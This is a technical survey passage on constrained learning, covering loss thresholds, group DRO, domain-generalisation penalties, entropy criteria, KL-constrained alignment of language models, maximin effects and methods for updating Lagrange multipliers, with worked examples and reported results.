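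Small positive thresholds do not change much. With the square loss ½(ŷ − y)², n examples in total and a common threshold τ, the squared errors on the training data add up to at most 2nτ. The constrained solution θ_τ also differs from θ_0 by a combination of the inputs, so

‖θ_τ − θ*‖ ≤ √(2nτ) / σ

where σ is the smallest singular value of the data matrix, a number that is close to zero when the inputs are nearly dependent on one another. For a given dataset, cutting the threshold to a hundredth cuts this bound to a tenth.

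Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide neural networks with a norm penalty. If the training loss falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by order √ε, plus an error that vanishes as the network widens. With the logistic loss, the parameters of a linear model grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest margin, again regardless of the weights.

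They illustrate the regression result with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. A linear model with 784 parameters reached the same weights under ERM, group DRO and fixed reweighting. A weak norm penalty of 0.1 left the three solutions the same, but a penalty of 10 kept the training loss above zero and made them differ.

These theorems assume long training without early stopping, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that very wide networks may behave differently from those used in practice. The theory also does not explain the Waterbirds result under standard settings, where group DRO beat ERM despite a perfect fit. Still, a designer who minimises a norm in the constrained form should set the thresholds well above the lowest loss the network could reach. Zhai and colleagues also suggest changing the loss function so that small groups get larger margins, or starting from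 a better pretrained model.

A recent alternative uses losses on held-out data, which can stay high after the training losses have vanished. Shen and colleagues fit only the last, linear layer to the training groups. They use the worst group's loss on a validation set to fit the rest of the network and to choose a parameter that limits how far the group weights may depart from equality. This avoids training a separate network for each candidate value of that parameter.

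### A penalty on differences between domains

A norm does not depend on which domain each example came from. Many domain-generalisation methods use this information by penalising differences between the training domains. CORAL, for example, penalises differences in the variances and correlations of the network's features. These methods usually add the penalty to the pooled loss with a fixed weight.

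Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, argue that this sum often harms the fit more than it helps generalisation. Across nine WILDS tasks, they found that CORAL had a smaller performance gap than ERM between familiar and new domains on seven, but ERM performed better in new domains on seven of the nine. In Python code completion, CORAL's accuracy fell from 70.6% on familiar projects to 65.9% on new ones, while ERM's fell further, from 75.4% to 67.9%, but remained higher.

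A small gap is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since a model that does badly everywhere has a small gap too. In predicting the activity of molecules, CORAL's average precision was 18.4 on familiar types of molecule and 17.9 on new ones, while ERM's was 27.8 and 27.2.

Sener and Koltun therefore minimise the penalty only among models with the lowest possible pooled loss:

minimise over θ: Penalty(θ), subject to θ minimising the pooled training loss

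The pooled loss is the average of the domains' average losses. If the network can reach zero loss in every domain, requiring a pooled loss of zero is the same as requiring zero loss in each domain. If it cannot, a condition on the pooled loss may still allow a high loss in one domain.

In practice, a deep network can't be trained to its lowest possible pooled loss, so Satisficing Domain Generalization aims for a point where the gradient of that loss is zero. Gradient descent still converges to such a point when its updates deviate from the gradient, provided the deviation at step t is within a bound that shrinks like 1/√t. At each step, the method therefore looks for the update with the lowest penalty among those whose expected distance from the gradient is at most D/√t, where D is a constant. The penalty strongly influences the direction of the updates early in training, but by the end they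 are almost the same as those of ERM.

The exact search over updates takes too much computation for a large network. Sener and Koltun simplify it by treating each parameter separately. They take the size of its update from the ordinary gradient and choose only the sign. An algorithm from data compression theory computes the probability of each sign.

The table gives their results in new domains. Higher numbers are better, and the measures differ between rows.

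| Task and measure | ERM | CORAL | CORAL, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs, F1 score | 31.0 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| Tumours at a new hospital, accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 75.2 |
| Molecules, average precision | 27.2 | 17.9 | 25.8 |
| Land use from satellites, worst-region accuracy | 32.8 | 31.0 | 33.9 |
| Amazon reviews, 10th-percentile accuracy | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| Python code, accuracy | 67.9 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
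| Wealth from satellites, worst-group correlation | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The constraint improved CORAL on all seven tasks. The constrained method also beat ERM on five. Sener and Koltun write that it beat ERM on six, but in their results it was 0.1 points behind on the Amazon reviews. Some of its leads over ERM are uncertain. On the tumour task, the standard deviation between training runs was 4.4 points for the constrained method and 6.4 for ERM.

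The constrained method was also meant to leave the fit unharmed, but it did so only approximately. On new data from familiar domains, it scored 56.0 on land use and 56.6 on the Amazon reviews, compared with 58.3 and 57.3 for ERM. One possible reason is that it made fewer passes through the data. It needs a separate gradient for every domain in a batch, which raised the time for one pass through the tumour data from 19 to 72 minutes, and Sener and Koltun gave all methods the same total running time.

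The constraint also raised the average accuracy of three methods on DomainBed, another collection of seven datasets. V-REx, which penalises differences in risk between domains, rose from 65.6% to 67.7%, though more than half of that increase came from a single dataset. CORAL rose from 67.5% to 68.2%, and Fish from 67.1% to 68.1%. ERM reached 66.6%.

Sener and Koltun assume that one model can do well in all domains, and they state that their formulation makes no sense when good results in the seen and unseen domains conflict. Suppose instead that shape predicts the label correctly in 75% of cases everywhere, while colour does so in 90% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other. If shape and colour err independently, the lowest pooled error is 15%, and the classifier that reaches it relies on colour alone. Requiring the best pooled fit therefore excludes the classifier that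 uses shape, however low its penalty is. In a new environment where colour is right in only 10% of cases, the chosen classifier is wrong in 90%.

A looser limit, such as 25% in each environment, avoids this by making the classifier based on shape feasible. A penalty on differences in risk would then select that classifier, because its error rate is the same in both environments. On ColoredMNIST, where the relationship between colour and label varies in this way, none of the three methods gained more than one percentage point from requiring the best pooled fit.

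### The entropy of the representation

Ahuja and colleagues instead minimise how much information the model retains about its input. Entropy measures this in bits. A quantity that takes two values with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, and a constant has 0. In the example with shape and colour, a representation that keeps both features has 1.47 bits in the first environment, because the colour adds 0.47 bits to the shape's 1 bit. Shape and colour each have 1 bit on their own, but only the shape allows perfect prediction. The shape alone is therefore the lowest-entropy representation with zero error.

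Low entropy can also point to the wrong feature. Suppose the label depends on two stable features plus some noise, and a third feature is a copy of the label with less noise. The copy then predicts the label better than the stable features do, and it contains less information than the two of them together. Both the risk limit and the entropy favour it. To exclude such copies, Ahuja and colleagues add an invariance condition, which requires the same final layer to be optimal in every training environment. If the copy's reliability varies between environments, no single final layer is optimal for it. Their full problem is

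minimise over f: Σ_e h_e(f), subject to (1/m) Σ_e R_e(f) ≤ r and the invariance condition

where h_e(f) is the entropy of the model's output in environment e, m is the number of training environments and r is a limit on the average risk.

They prove that this problem has the right solutions in two linear settings. The first is a classification problem in which the stable features determine the label except for random errors at a rate q, and the values of those features in new environments stay within the range seen in training. Minimising entropy with r = q finds a classifier that is optimal for the worst environment, while ERM and invariant risk minimisation fail. The second is a regression problem in which some misleading feature is correlated with the noise in the label. Minimising entropy under the risk limit alone fails there, so the invariance condition is essential.

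With two environments and r = 0.1, a model with error rates of 0 and 0.2 meets the limit on the average. Limiting each environment's error rate to 0.1 would exclude that model, but might raise the lowest achievable entropy.

In the classification theorem, setting a separate limit of q for each environment would change nothing. The random errors are independent of the features and equally common everywhere, so no classifier can have an error rate below q in any environment. If the average is at most q, the rate must therefore be exactly q in each. In the regression setting, the noise may differ between environments. If its variance is 1 in one environment and 3 in another, the stable predictor has an average risk of 2, so it satisfies an average limit of 2 but not a limit of 2 in each environment. Separate limits would have to be adjusted to the noise in each environment.

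Setting a separate loss limit for each environment also does not fix every failure of the entropy criterion. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, construct a case in which the stable feature takes six equally likely values, from −4 to 4, and its sign gives the label, apart from possible noise. A misleading feature is +1 or −1 according to the label in one training environment, and +0.5 or −0.5 in the other. A classifier that uses only the misleading feature makes no errors in either environment and needs 1 bit, while the six values of the stable feature need 2.58 bits. This classifier meets any separate limits and the invariance condition, and has the lowest entropy of all the accurate classifiers. In the test environment the misleading feature has the opposite sign, so every prediction is wrong.

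For their experiments, Ahuja and colleagues replaced the constrained problem with a weighted sum of the risk, an invariance penalty and the variance of the representation. They used the variance instead of the entropy because the entropy is hard to compute and the variance gives an upper bound on it. The table shows accuracy in the test environments, where "compression" means the variance term and IRM means invariant risk minimisation.

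| Dataset | ERM | ERM + compression | IRM | IRM + compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, shape contains all information about the label | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, colour adds information | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita, animals at new locations | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO, objects on misleading backgrounds | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

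Compression improved ERM on all four datasets, and the invariance penalty helped most on the second, as the theory predicts. These results support using compression as a penalty, but the experiments did not test whether a fixed limit on the risk works better than a weight, or whether a separate limit for each domain works better than one limit on the average risk.

### The distance from an existing model

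When a good model already exists, one can change it as little as possible while bringing every loss within its limit. This is a natural objective for a large pretrained model, whose abilities took far more data to build than anyone has for the correction. Language models and image generators produce outputs at random, so the distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions. For a fixed input, let π_ref(y) be the probability that the existing model, called the reference, produces output y, and let π(y) be the new probability:

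KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In this field the limits usually concern rewards, which are scores for qualities such as helpfulness or safety:

minimise over π: KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E_π[r_i(y)] ≥ b_i for every i

With −r_i as the loss and −b_i as the threshold, this is the constrained form. Its Lagrangian is

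L(π, λ) = KL(π‖π_ref) + Σ_i λ_i (b_i − E_π[r_i(y)])

To minimise it over π for fixed multipliers, define a reweighted version of the reference:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(Σ_i λ_i r_i(y)) / Z(λ)

Here Z(λ) is the sum of the numerators over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log π_ref(y) = log π_λ(y) − Σ_i λ_i r_i(y) + log Z(λ). Inserting this into the divergence turns the Lagrangian into

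L(π, λ) = KL(π‖π_λ) + Σ_i λ_i b_i − log Z(λ)

Only the first term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π = π_λ. For any multipliers, the best model is therefore the reference with each probability multiplied by exp(Σ_i λ_i r_i(y)) and then rescaled. We then choose the multipliers that maximise Σ_i λ_i b_i − log Z(λ). *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) relies on the fact that problems of this kind have no duality gap if some distribution strictly satisfies all the bounds.

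Take a reference that gives each of two answers with probability 0.5. The first answer has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, and the mean reward must be at least 0.8. Reweighting gives the first answer a probability of

e^λ / (e^λ + 1) = 0.8, so e^λ = 4 and λ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The new distribution is (0.8, 0.2), and its divergence from the reference is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193. The dual gives the same value, 0.8 ln 4 − ln 2.5 ≈ 0.193. Raising the required mean to 0.9 requires λ = ln 9 and almost doubles the divergence, to 0.368. A mean of 1 can be reached only in the limit as the multiplier λ goes to infinity.

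Reweighting multiplies the reference's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. If the reference never gives a safe answer to some question, reweighting can't add one. The regulariser also preserves the reference's faults wherever no loss limit forces a change.

The same derivation covers environments. Suppose several groups of users send different prompts, and the mean reward has to reach b_e in every group e. Let p_e(x) be the distribution of prompts in group e and p(x) the distribution over which the designer averages the divergence. The solution is then proportional to

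π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) · Σ_e λ_e p_e(x)/p(x) )

The change is largest for prompts typical of groups with large multipliers. Two groups that send the same prompts necessarily get the same answers.

Work on language models usually adds a main reward r_0 and maximises E[r_0] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) under limits on the other rewards. The optimal model is then the reference reweighted by exp((r_0 + Σ_i λ_i r_i)/β). The designer has to choose both β and the limits, whereas minimising the divergence alone needs only the limits. *One-Shot Safety Alignment* first finds the multipliers λ_i from a formula for the dual, without training a language model, and then trains the model once with those multipliers.

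In theory the reweighted distribution is exact, but a network with a fixed number of parameters may be unable to represent it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, point out that the one-shot approach therefore doesn't find the best model among those the network can represent. Methods that alternate between updating the model and the multipliers often fail to converge. Zhang, Li and colleagues developed an iterative method based on the dual, and prove that methods of this kind can find an optimal constrained model up to an error that depends on how well the network can represent the required distributions. They tested theirs on PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, two collections of human judgements about the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers.

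*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the reweighting when the model generates its answers. It uses a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm, and limits the expected cost. Finding the best model then reduces to finding a single number, λ. The method favours answers with a high net reward, which is the reward minus λ times the cost, so at λ = 0 it considers only helpfulness.

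Fine-tuning can minimise the loss on a task instead of the distance from the reference. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this subject to requirements specific to the application. It enforces them with logarithmic barriers, terms that grow without bound as the model approaches a limit from the inside.

In *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025) apply constraints to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They consider fine-tuning one model for several rewards and combining several pretrained models that each emphasise a different quality. In both cases, improving one quality can worsen another. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) adjusts the multipliers while the model generates samples, so the network does not need retraining each time they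 change.

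## What do the multipliers say about the environments, and how are they found?

In a convex problem, a designer who knows the right multipliers can use ordinary training on a weighted loss instead of enforcing a loss limit in every environment. The multipliers also show which environments determine the solution, although what a multiplier means depends on the form of the problem.

### The hardest mixture of environments

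The epigraph form minimises t subject to R_e(f) ≤ t in every environment. With a multiplier q_e ≥ 0 for each limit, its Lagrangian is

t + Σ_e q_e (R_e(f) − t) = Σ_e q_e R_e(f) + t(1 − Σ_e q_e)

The dual problem first minimises this over f and t. If the multipliers do not sum to 1, an extreme value of t makes the Lagrangian as low as one likes. Only multipliers that sum to 1 are therefore of any use, and for them the last term vanishes. The dual problem becomes

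maximise over q: min over f of Σ_e q_e R_e(f), with q_e ≥ 0 and Σ_e q_e = 1

The sum is the risk on a mixed population in which a share q_e of the data comes from environment e. ERM minimises the same sum, with the shares fixed by the training data. Solving the dual means finding the mixture for which the lowest risk any model can achieve is highest.

In the running example, let q be the share of environment 2 in the mixture. The best prediction is then w = 1 + 2q, and its risk is 4q(1 − q). At q = 0.1 the risk is 0.36, the ERM value from before. The risk reaches its maximum of 1 at q = 0.5, where w = 2 is the min-max solution.

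Now suppose again that the labels in environment 2 have a variance of 3. The lowest risk on the mixture becomes 4q(1 − q) + 3q, which peaks when the weight q on environment 2 is 0.875, up from 0.5, although the best prediction there is still 3. A large weight in the min-max form can therefore be a sign of noisy labels.

### What the multipliers add up to

In the constrained form, there is no variable t to tie the multipliers together, so they only have to be nonnegative. Let Λ be their sum, and suppose it is positive. With q_e = λ_e/Λ, the Lagrangian is

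Ω(f) + Λ Σ_e q_e (R_e(f) − τ_e)

The shares q_e again describe a mixture of environments, and Λ sets the weight of the loss on that mixture against the regulariser.

For the running example with τ = 2.25 in both environments, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives the best w for any multipliers:

w = (2λ_1 + 6λ_2) / (1 + 2λ_1 + 2λ_2)

Try λ_1 = 0. Inserting w into the Lagrangian gives the dual function

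d(0, λ_2) = 9λ_2 / (1 + 2λ_2) − 2.25λ_2

Its derivative, 9/(1 + 2λ_2)² − 2.25, is zero at λ_2 = 0.5. At that point, w = 1.5 and the dual function equals 1.125, the smallest regulariser value found earlier. By weak duality, no other multipliers can give a higher value, so (0, 0.5) solves the dual problem.

Environment 1 has a risk of only 0.25 at this solution, far below its limit, and its multiplier is zero. This holds in general when the duality gap is zero. If f* solves the constrained problem and λ* solves the dual, then

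Ω(f*) = d(λ*) ≤ Ω(f*) + Σ_e λ*_e (R_e(f*) − τ_e) ≤ Ω(f*)

Both ends are the same, so the sum must be zero. None of its terms is positive, so each one is zero:

λ*_e (R_e(f*) − τ_e) = 0 for every e

By complementary slackness, an environment whose loss is below its limit has a multiplier of zero, so any environment with a positive multiplier is exactly at its limit. In the min-max form, only the environments with the highest risk can have positive multipliers.

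Removing the loss limit for an environment with zero weight leaves f* optimal, because the remaining multipliers are enough to prove that no smaller value of the regulariser is possible. But we have to solve the problem to find out which limits are superfluous, and changing the thresholds can make them matter again.

A positive multiplier is the rate at which the smallest achievable value of Ω falls as the limit loosens. Doubling Ω therefore doubles every multiplier without changing the model. Label noise does not affect the multipliers if the thresholds allow for it. In the noisy example with thresholds of 2.25 and 5.25, the multipliers are still 0 and 0.5, whereas the min-max weight on environment 2 rose to 0.875.

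### Maximin effects

Linear regression offers a case where one can draw the dual solution. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, suppose that each environment has its own coefficients b_e, so that the label is x·b_e plus noise, while the inputs have the same distribution everywhere. Let S be the average of xxᵀ, which is the input covariance if the inputs have mean zero. The explained variance of a model with coefficients β is the amount by which it lowers the squared error compared with always predicting zero:

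V_e(β) = R_e(0) − R_e(β) = 2βᵀS b_e − βᵀSβ

The maximin effect is the β that maximises the smallest explained variance across environments. In epigraph form, the limits are R_e(β) ≤ R_e(0) + t, so each environment's threshold is the loss of the zero prediction plus a common margin t, which is negative if β has a lower loss than the zero prediction in every environment.

Now let H be the convex hull of the coefficients, meaning all the mixtures b = Σ_e q_e b_e. The explained variance is linear in b, so its minimum over H is also its minimum over the environments:

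min_e V_e(β) = min over b in H of (2βᵀS b − βᵀSβ)

The expression is concave in β and linear in b, which allows us to exchange the maximum over β with the minimum over b. For a fixed b the best choice is β = b, with the value bᵀS b. Hence

max over β of min_e V_e(β) = min over b in H of bᵀS b

The solution is the point of the hull nearest to the origin, with distances measured by S, and the multipliers q_e are its coordinates within the hull. The argument holds only if all environments share the same S, because otherwise the term βᵀSβ would differ between them.

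Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrate this with two independent standard normal inputs and coefficients (1, η), where η varies evenly between −4 and 6. Pooled regression gives (1, 1). Its explained variance is 2η, which averages 2 but falls to −8 at η = −4, far worse than predicting zero. The maximin effect is the coefficient vector nearest the origin, (1, 0), which keeps the stable coefficient, drops the one that changes sign, and has an explained variance of 1 for every η.

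The choice of baseline changes the solution. If we treat the running example as regression on a single constant input, the hull is the interval from 1 to 3, and the maximin effect is w = 1, with all the weight on environment 1. The explained variances are 1 and 5 at w = 1, compared with 0 and 8 at the min-max solution w = 2. The zero prediction has a loss of 9 in environment 2, so almost any positive w improves on it there.

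If the hull contains the origin, the maximin effect is zero, because no linear model beats the zero prediction in every environment. Meinshausen and Bühlmann regard this as a warning that standard regression may mislead. A new environment can only enlarge the hull, so it either leaves the solution unchanged or moves it closer to zero. By contrast, a few outlying coefficients can drastically shift the solution that minimises the largest residual variance.

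They also tried the method on ten years of prices for twelve financial futures, using the past five minutes of returns to predict the next minute of the euro–dollar exchange rate. Least squares fitted the early part of the training period best, so it did much worse on later data, even with over half a million observations for 60 parameters. The maximin estimator, which used three consecutive blocks of the training period as environments, performed more evenly in training and better on the later data. They acknowledge that the division into blocks was rather arbitrary.

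*Magging* (2014) uses the same idea as a simple way to aggregate estimates from separate groups, which suits large datasets. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) lets the target population have its own input distribution, which then affects the weights. Suppose two environments have coefficients (2, 0) and (0, 1). If the target inputs are independent with variance 1, the nearest point to the origin is (0.4, 0.8), with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. If the second input has variance 4 instead, the nearest point is (1, 0.5), with equal weights. The relationship between inputs and labels in each environment is the same in both cases, so the multipliers depend on the target input distribution as well as the environments.

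### From squared error to cross-entropy

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, extend this approach to classification. They have labelled data from several source environments but only unlabelled inputs from the target. Their method applies each source's label distribution P_e(y | x) to the target's inputs and minimises the worst loss over mixtures of these distributions. For a linear classifier with parameters θ, the problem has the form

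minimise over θ: max over q of Σ_e q_e θ·μ_e + A(θ)

The vector μ_e measures how the labels in environment e are associated with the inputs, while A(θ) depends only on the inputs. As in the regression problem, the environments enter only through a term that is linear in the weights. But A is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials instead of a quadratic, so the solution has no closed form and an algorithm has to find it.

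The solution θ is unique, but the weights need not be. When the sources have very similar label distributions, different weights give almost the same risk, and small changes in the data can move the weights a lot. When one source takes nearly all the weight, the weights lie on the boundary of their allowed set. In both cases the usual confidence intervals, based on a normal distribution, can fail, and Guo and colleagues replace them with intervals based on random perturbations. A classifier can therefore be well determined even when its multipliers are a poor guide to which environment is hardest.

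### Raising the multipliers step by step

For most problems nobody can write down the dual function, but following its slope is easy. If f_t minimises the Lagrangian at the multipliers λ_t, the excess R_e(f_t) − τ_e is the slope of the dual function in the direction of λ_e, wherever that slope exists. Projected dual ascent repeats two steps:

f_t = a minimiser of L(f, λ_t)

λ_e,t+1 = max(0, λ_e,t + η(R_e(f_t) − τ_e))

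The step size η controls how fast the multipliers change, and taking the maximum with zero keeps them nonnegative. The dual function is a minimum of functions that are linear in λ, so it is concave even when the model is a neural network, and the difficult part for networks is the first step.

In the running example, both multipliers start at zero and η = 0.05. With no weight on the losses, minimising the regulariser gives w = 0, where the risks are 1 and 9. The risk in environment 1 is 1.25 below its limit, so its multiplier stays at zero. The risk in environment 2 is 6.75 above its limit, so its multiplier rises to 0.05 × 6.75 ≈ 0.338.

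| Multiplier updates | λ_2 | w | Risk in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.338 | 1.21 | 3.21 |
| 2 | 0.385 | 1.31 | 2.87 |
| Limit of the sequence | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Near the solution, each update removes about 22% of the remaining error in λ_2. A larger step speeds up convergence up to a point, but with η = 0.5 the multiplier eventually alternates between about 0.34 and 0.81 without converging. Meanwhile, w alternates between 1.22, which breaks the limit, and 1.85, which makes the regulariser larger than necessary.

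With a network, exact minimisation takes too long, so most methods take one gradient step on the parameters and then one on the multipliers. This adds another source of oscillation, since the model lags behind the multipliers. A multiplier keeps rising for as long as the risk is above its limit. By the time the model reaches the limit the weight is too high, and the risk continues to fall well below it. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, study a common remedy, which adds a term for the latest change in the excess. With g_t = R_e(f_t) − τ_e, the update is

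λ_t+1 = max(0, λ_t + η g_t + ω(g_t − g_t−1))

When the excess is shrinking, the last term is negative, so the multiplier rises more slowly. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) treats the procedure as a control problem, like a thermostat's, in which the excess is the error signal and the multiplier is the control setting.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the extra term has the same effect as the augmented Lagrangian, an older method that adds a squared penalty on the excess to the ordinary Lagrangian. The two methods produce exactly the same sequence of models for equality constraints and converge to the same solutions for inequalities. A larger ω damps the oscillations more but can make the problem badly conditioned, meaning much steeper in some directions than in others. The equivalence requires a single gradient step on the model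 between multiplier updates. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian itself when there are several steps.

The multipliers can converge without the final model being feasible. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) point out in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* that, in a non-convex problem, dual ascent can reach nearly the right objective value while its last model still breaks a limit.

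### Group DRO's multiplicative update

In the min-max form the weights have to sum to 1, and group DRO maintains this by multiplying and rescaling. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, start with each environment's share of the data and then apply

q_e ← q_e exp(η R_e(f)) / Σ_j q_j exp(η R_j(f))

before each gradient step on the weighted loss. Only differences between the risks matter, since a constant added to all of them cancels.

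In the running example, 90% of the data comes from environment 1, and the ERM solution has risks of 0.04 and 3.24. With η = 0.5, the first update multiplies the ratio q_2/q_1 by exp(0.5 × 3.2) ≈ 5, which raises the weight on environment 2 from 0.1 to 0.355. With an exact minimisation after each update, the second update raises the weight to 0.496, close to the solution of 0.5. Unlike projected ascent, the multiplicative update never sets a weight exactly to zero.

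Sagawa and colleagues introduced this version because an earlier algorithm, which at each step picked the group with the highest average loss, was unstable in some of their settings. Gradual changes in the weights also made a convergence proof possible. For convex losses with bounded size and slope, the average of the models over T steps has an expected error of at most a constant times

m √(log m / T)

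where m is the number of groups and the error is the excess of the worst-case risk over its minimum. One pass through the data took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

Under this bound, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of m² log m / ε² examples. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reduces this to m log m / ε². Its first algorithm draws one example from every group at each step, which makes the estimates of the risks and gradients less noisy. A second algorithm achieves the same total with one example per step by treating the choice of group as a multi-armed bandit problem, with one arm per group. Any method needs at least about m/ε² examples in general, so this result is within a factor of log m of the optimum. With 20 hospitals, the new bound is 20 times smaller than the earlier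 one. These guarantees apply to convex problems and do not predict how many steps a neural network will need.

### Small groups and outliers

The multiplier updates use estimated risks, which are noisy for small groups. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 1 and a batch contains four examples from one hospital, that hospital's estimated risk has a standard error of 0.5. With a step size of 0.05, chance alone moves its multiplier by about 0.025 per update. A smaller step size averages out more of the noise, but the multiplier takes longer to reach the right weight.

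Zhang and colleagues also analyse groups of unequal size. Their first method draws from each group in proportion to its number of examples n_e, and its error in group e is of order √(n_max log m)/n_e, where n_max is the size of the largest group. Their second method draws a batch from every group at each step, with larger batches for larger groups, and reduces the error to order (1/n_min + 1/√n_e) log m, where n_min is the size of the smallest group. Suppose the largest group has 10,000 examples and the smallest 100. Without constants and logarithms, the first bound for the smallest group is √10,000/100 = 1, which is useless for losses between 0 and 1 because they can never differ by more than 1. The second bound is 0.11, close to the bound of 0.1 for training on that group alone.

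More careful sampling does not help if the 100 examples are unrepresentative. Konti and colleagues therefore replace each group's average loss with the worst average loss over all distributions within a given distance of the group's sample. For neural networks, they approximate this by shifting each training example in the direction that raises its loss, with a penalty for the distance moved. The weights then depend on these inflated losses.

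A group can also dominate because its risk is high whatever the model does. To limit this, Zhang and colleagues minimise the average of the k highest risks, which amounts to capping every weight at 1/k. Setting k = 1 gives group DRO, and setting k = m gives the plain average over groups. The cap stops a single outlier from taking all the weight, but it also withdraws protection from a small hospital that does badly for reasons a better model could fix.

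### Learned multipliers or fixed weights?

If the right multipliers are constants, one could try to guess them and train only once. In the running example, a fixed weight of 0.5 on environment 2's loss gives w = 1.5. A weight of 0.4 gives a risk of 2.78, which breaks the limit of 2.25, and a weight of 0.6 gives 1.86, which is lower than necessary. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for convex losses under mild conditions, but finding them requires solving the dual problem. A simple rule such as weighting groups inversely to their size can give weights that are far from suitable. On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, this rule seemed to overemphasise the rarest group to the detriment of the others.

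For non-convex losses, there may be no fixed weights that lead to the min-max solution. Sagawa and colleagues construct two losses for which the min-max solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.

The broader case against fixed weights comes from Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*. They use a similar example with one parameter:

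minimise over x between 0 and π/2: cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε

For ε = 0.6 the solution has sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8. With a fixed weight c, the sum cos x + c sin x is concave, so its minimum lies at an end of the interval. Any c below 1, including the correct multiplier of 0.75, gives x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. Any c above 1 gives x = 0, where the objective is 1, higher than the 0.8 at the solution.

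Plain gradient descent-ascent fails here too, because the Lagrangian curves downwards at the solution and the model moves away from it. The augmented Lagrangian fixes this by adding (c/2)(sin x − 0.6)², where c is now the strength of the squared penalty. At the solution, the second derivative of the Lagrangian is −1.25 and the new term adds c cos² x = 0.64c, so the curvature is positive once c exceeds about 1.95. With the damped multiplier update, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right solution at every ε they tested. In a non-convex problem, success therefore depends on the update rule as well as on learning the multipliers.

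Their second argument is that a learned multiplier is easier to tune than a fixed weight. They trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. None came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a learned multiplier, and 15 of them hit the target. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. Learning the multiplier added about 5% to the running time.

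This comparison somewhat favours the multiplier, because a step size only has to be good enough for convergence, while a weight has to be right. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a suitable weight. The task was also tiny, and each run took about five seconds. A larger experiment required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero. There, a systematic search for the weight took seven complete training runs, while a constrained method can solve the problem in one.

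They also argue that a stated limit makes a model's developer accountable. Raising the permitted error at a hospital from 10% to 12% is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning.

One objection comes from an early experiment in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (2017), which found that penalties performed much better than strict constraints and made training more stable. The experiment enforced the strict constraints by replacing them with linear approximations at every step. When two constraints were slightly incompatible, their approximations met far from the real constraint surfaces. The result is evidence against that technique, but the experiment did not test learned multipliers.

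Ramirez and colleagues list other objections, including that penalties are simpler to implement and often work well enough, and that noise in small batches can keep multipliers from settling. They also accept that a penalty is more natural for a preference without a clear threshold, such as a regulariser. The constrained form is consistent with this, since it limits only the losses. The objection is more serious when nobody knows what loss is acceptable, because the designer then has to search for thresholds instead of weights. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) observe in *Resilient Constrained Learning* that one can often judge a requirement's effect on performance only by solving the whole problem.

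### When the limits cannot all be met

A multiplier that never stops growing often means that its limit is impossible to meet. In the running example, no w is feasible when the threshold τ is 0.5. Dual ascent drives w towards 2, where both risks are 0.5 above their limits, so both multipliers rise by 0.025 at every step without end.

Hounie and colleagues let the limits adjust during training, at a price. Each threshold τ_e may rise by an amount u_e ≥ 0, and a convex function h sets the cost of these relaxations:

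minimise over f and u: Ω(f) + h(u), subject to R_e(f) ≤ τ_e + u_e for every e

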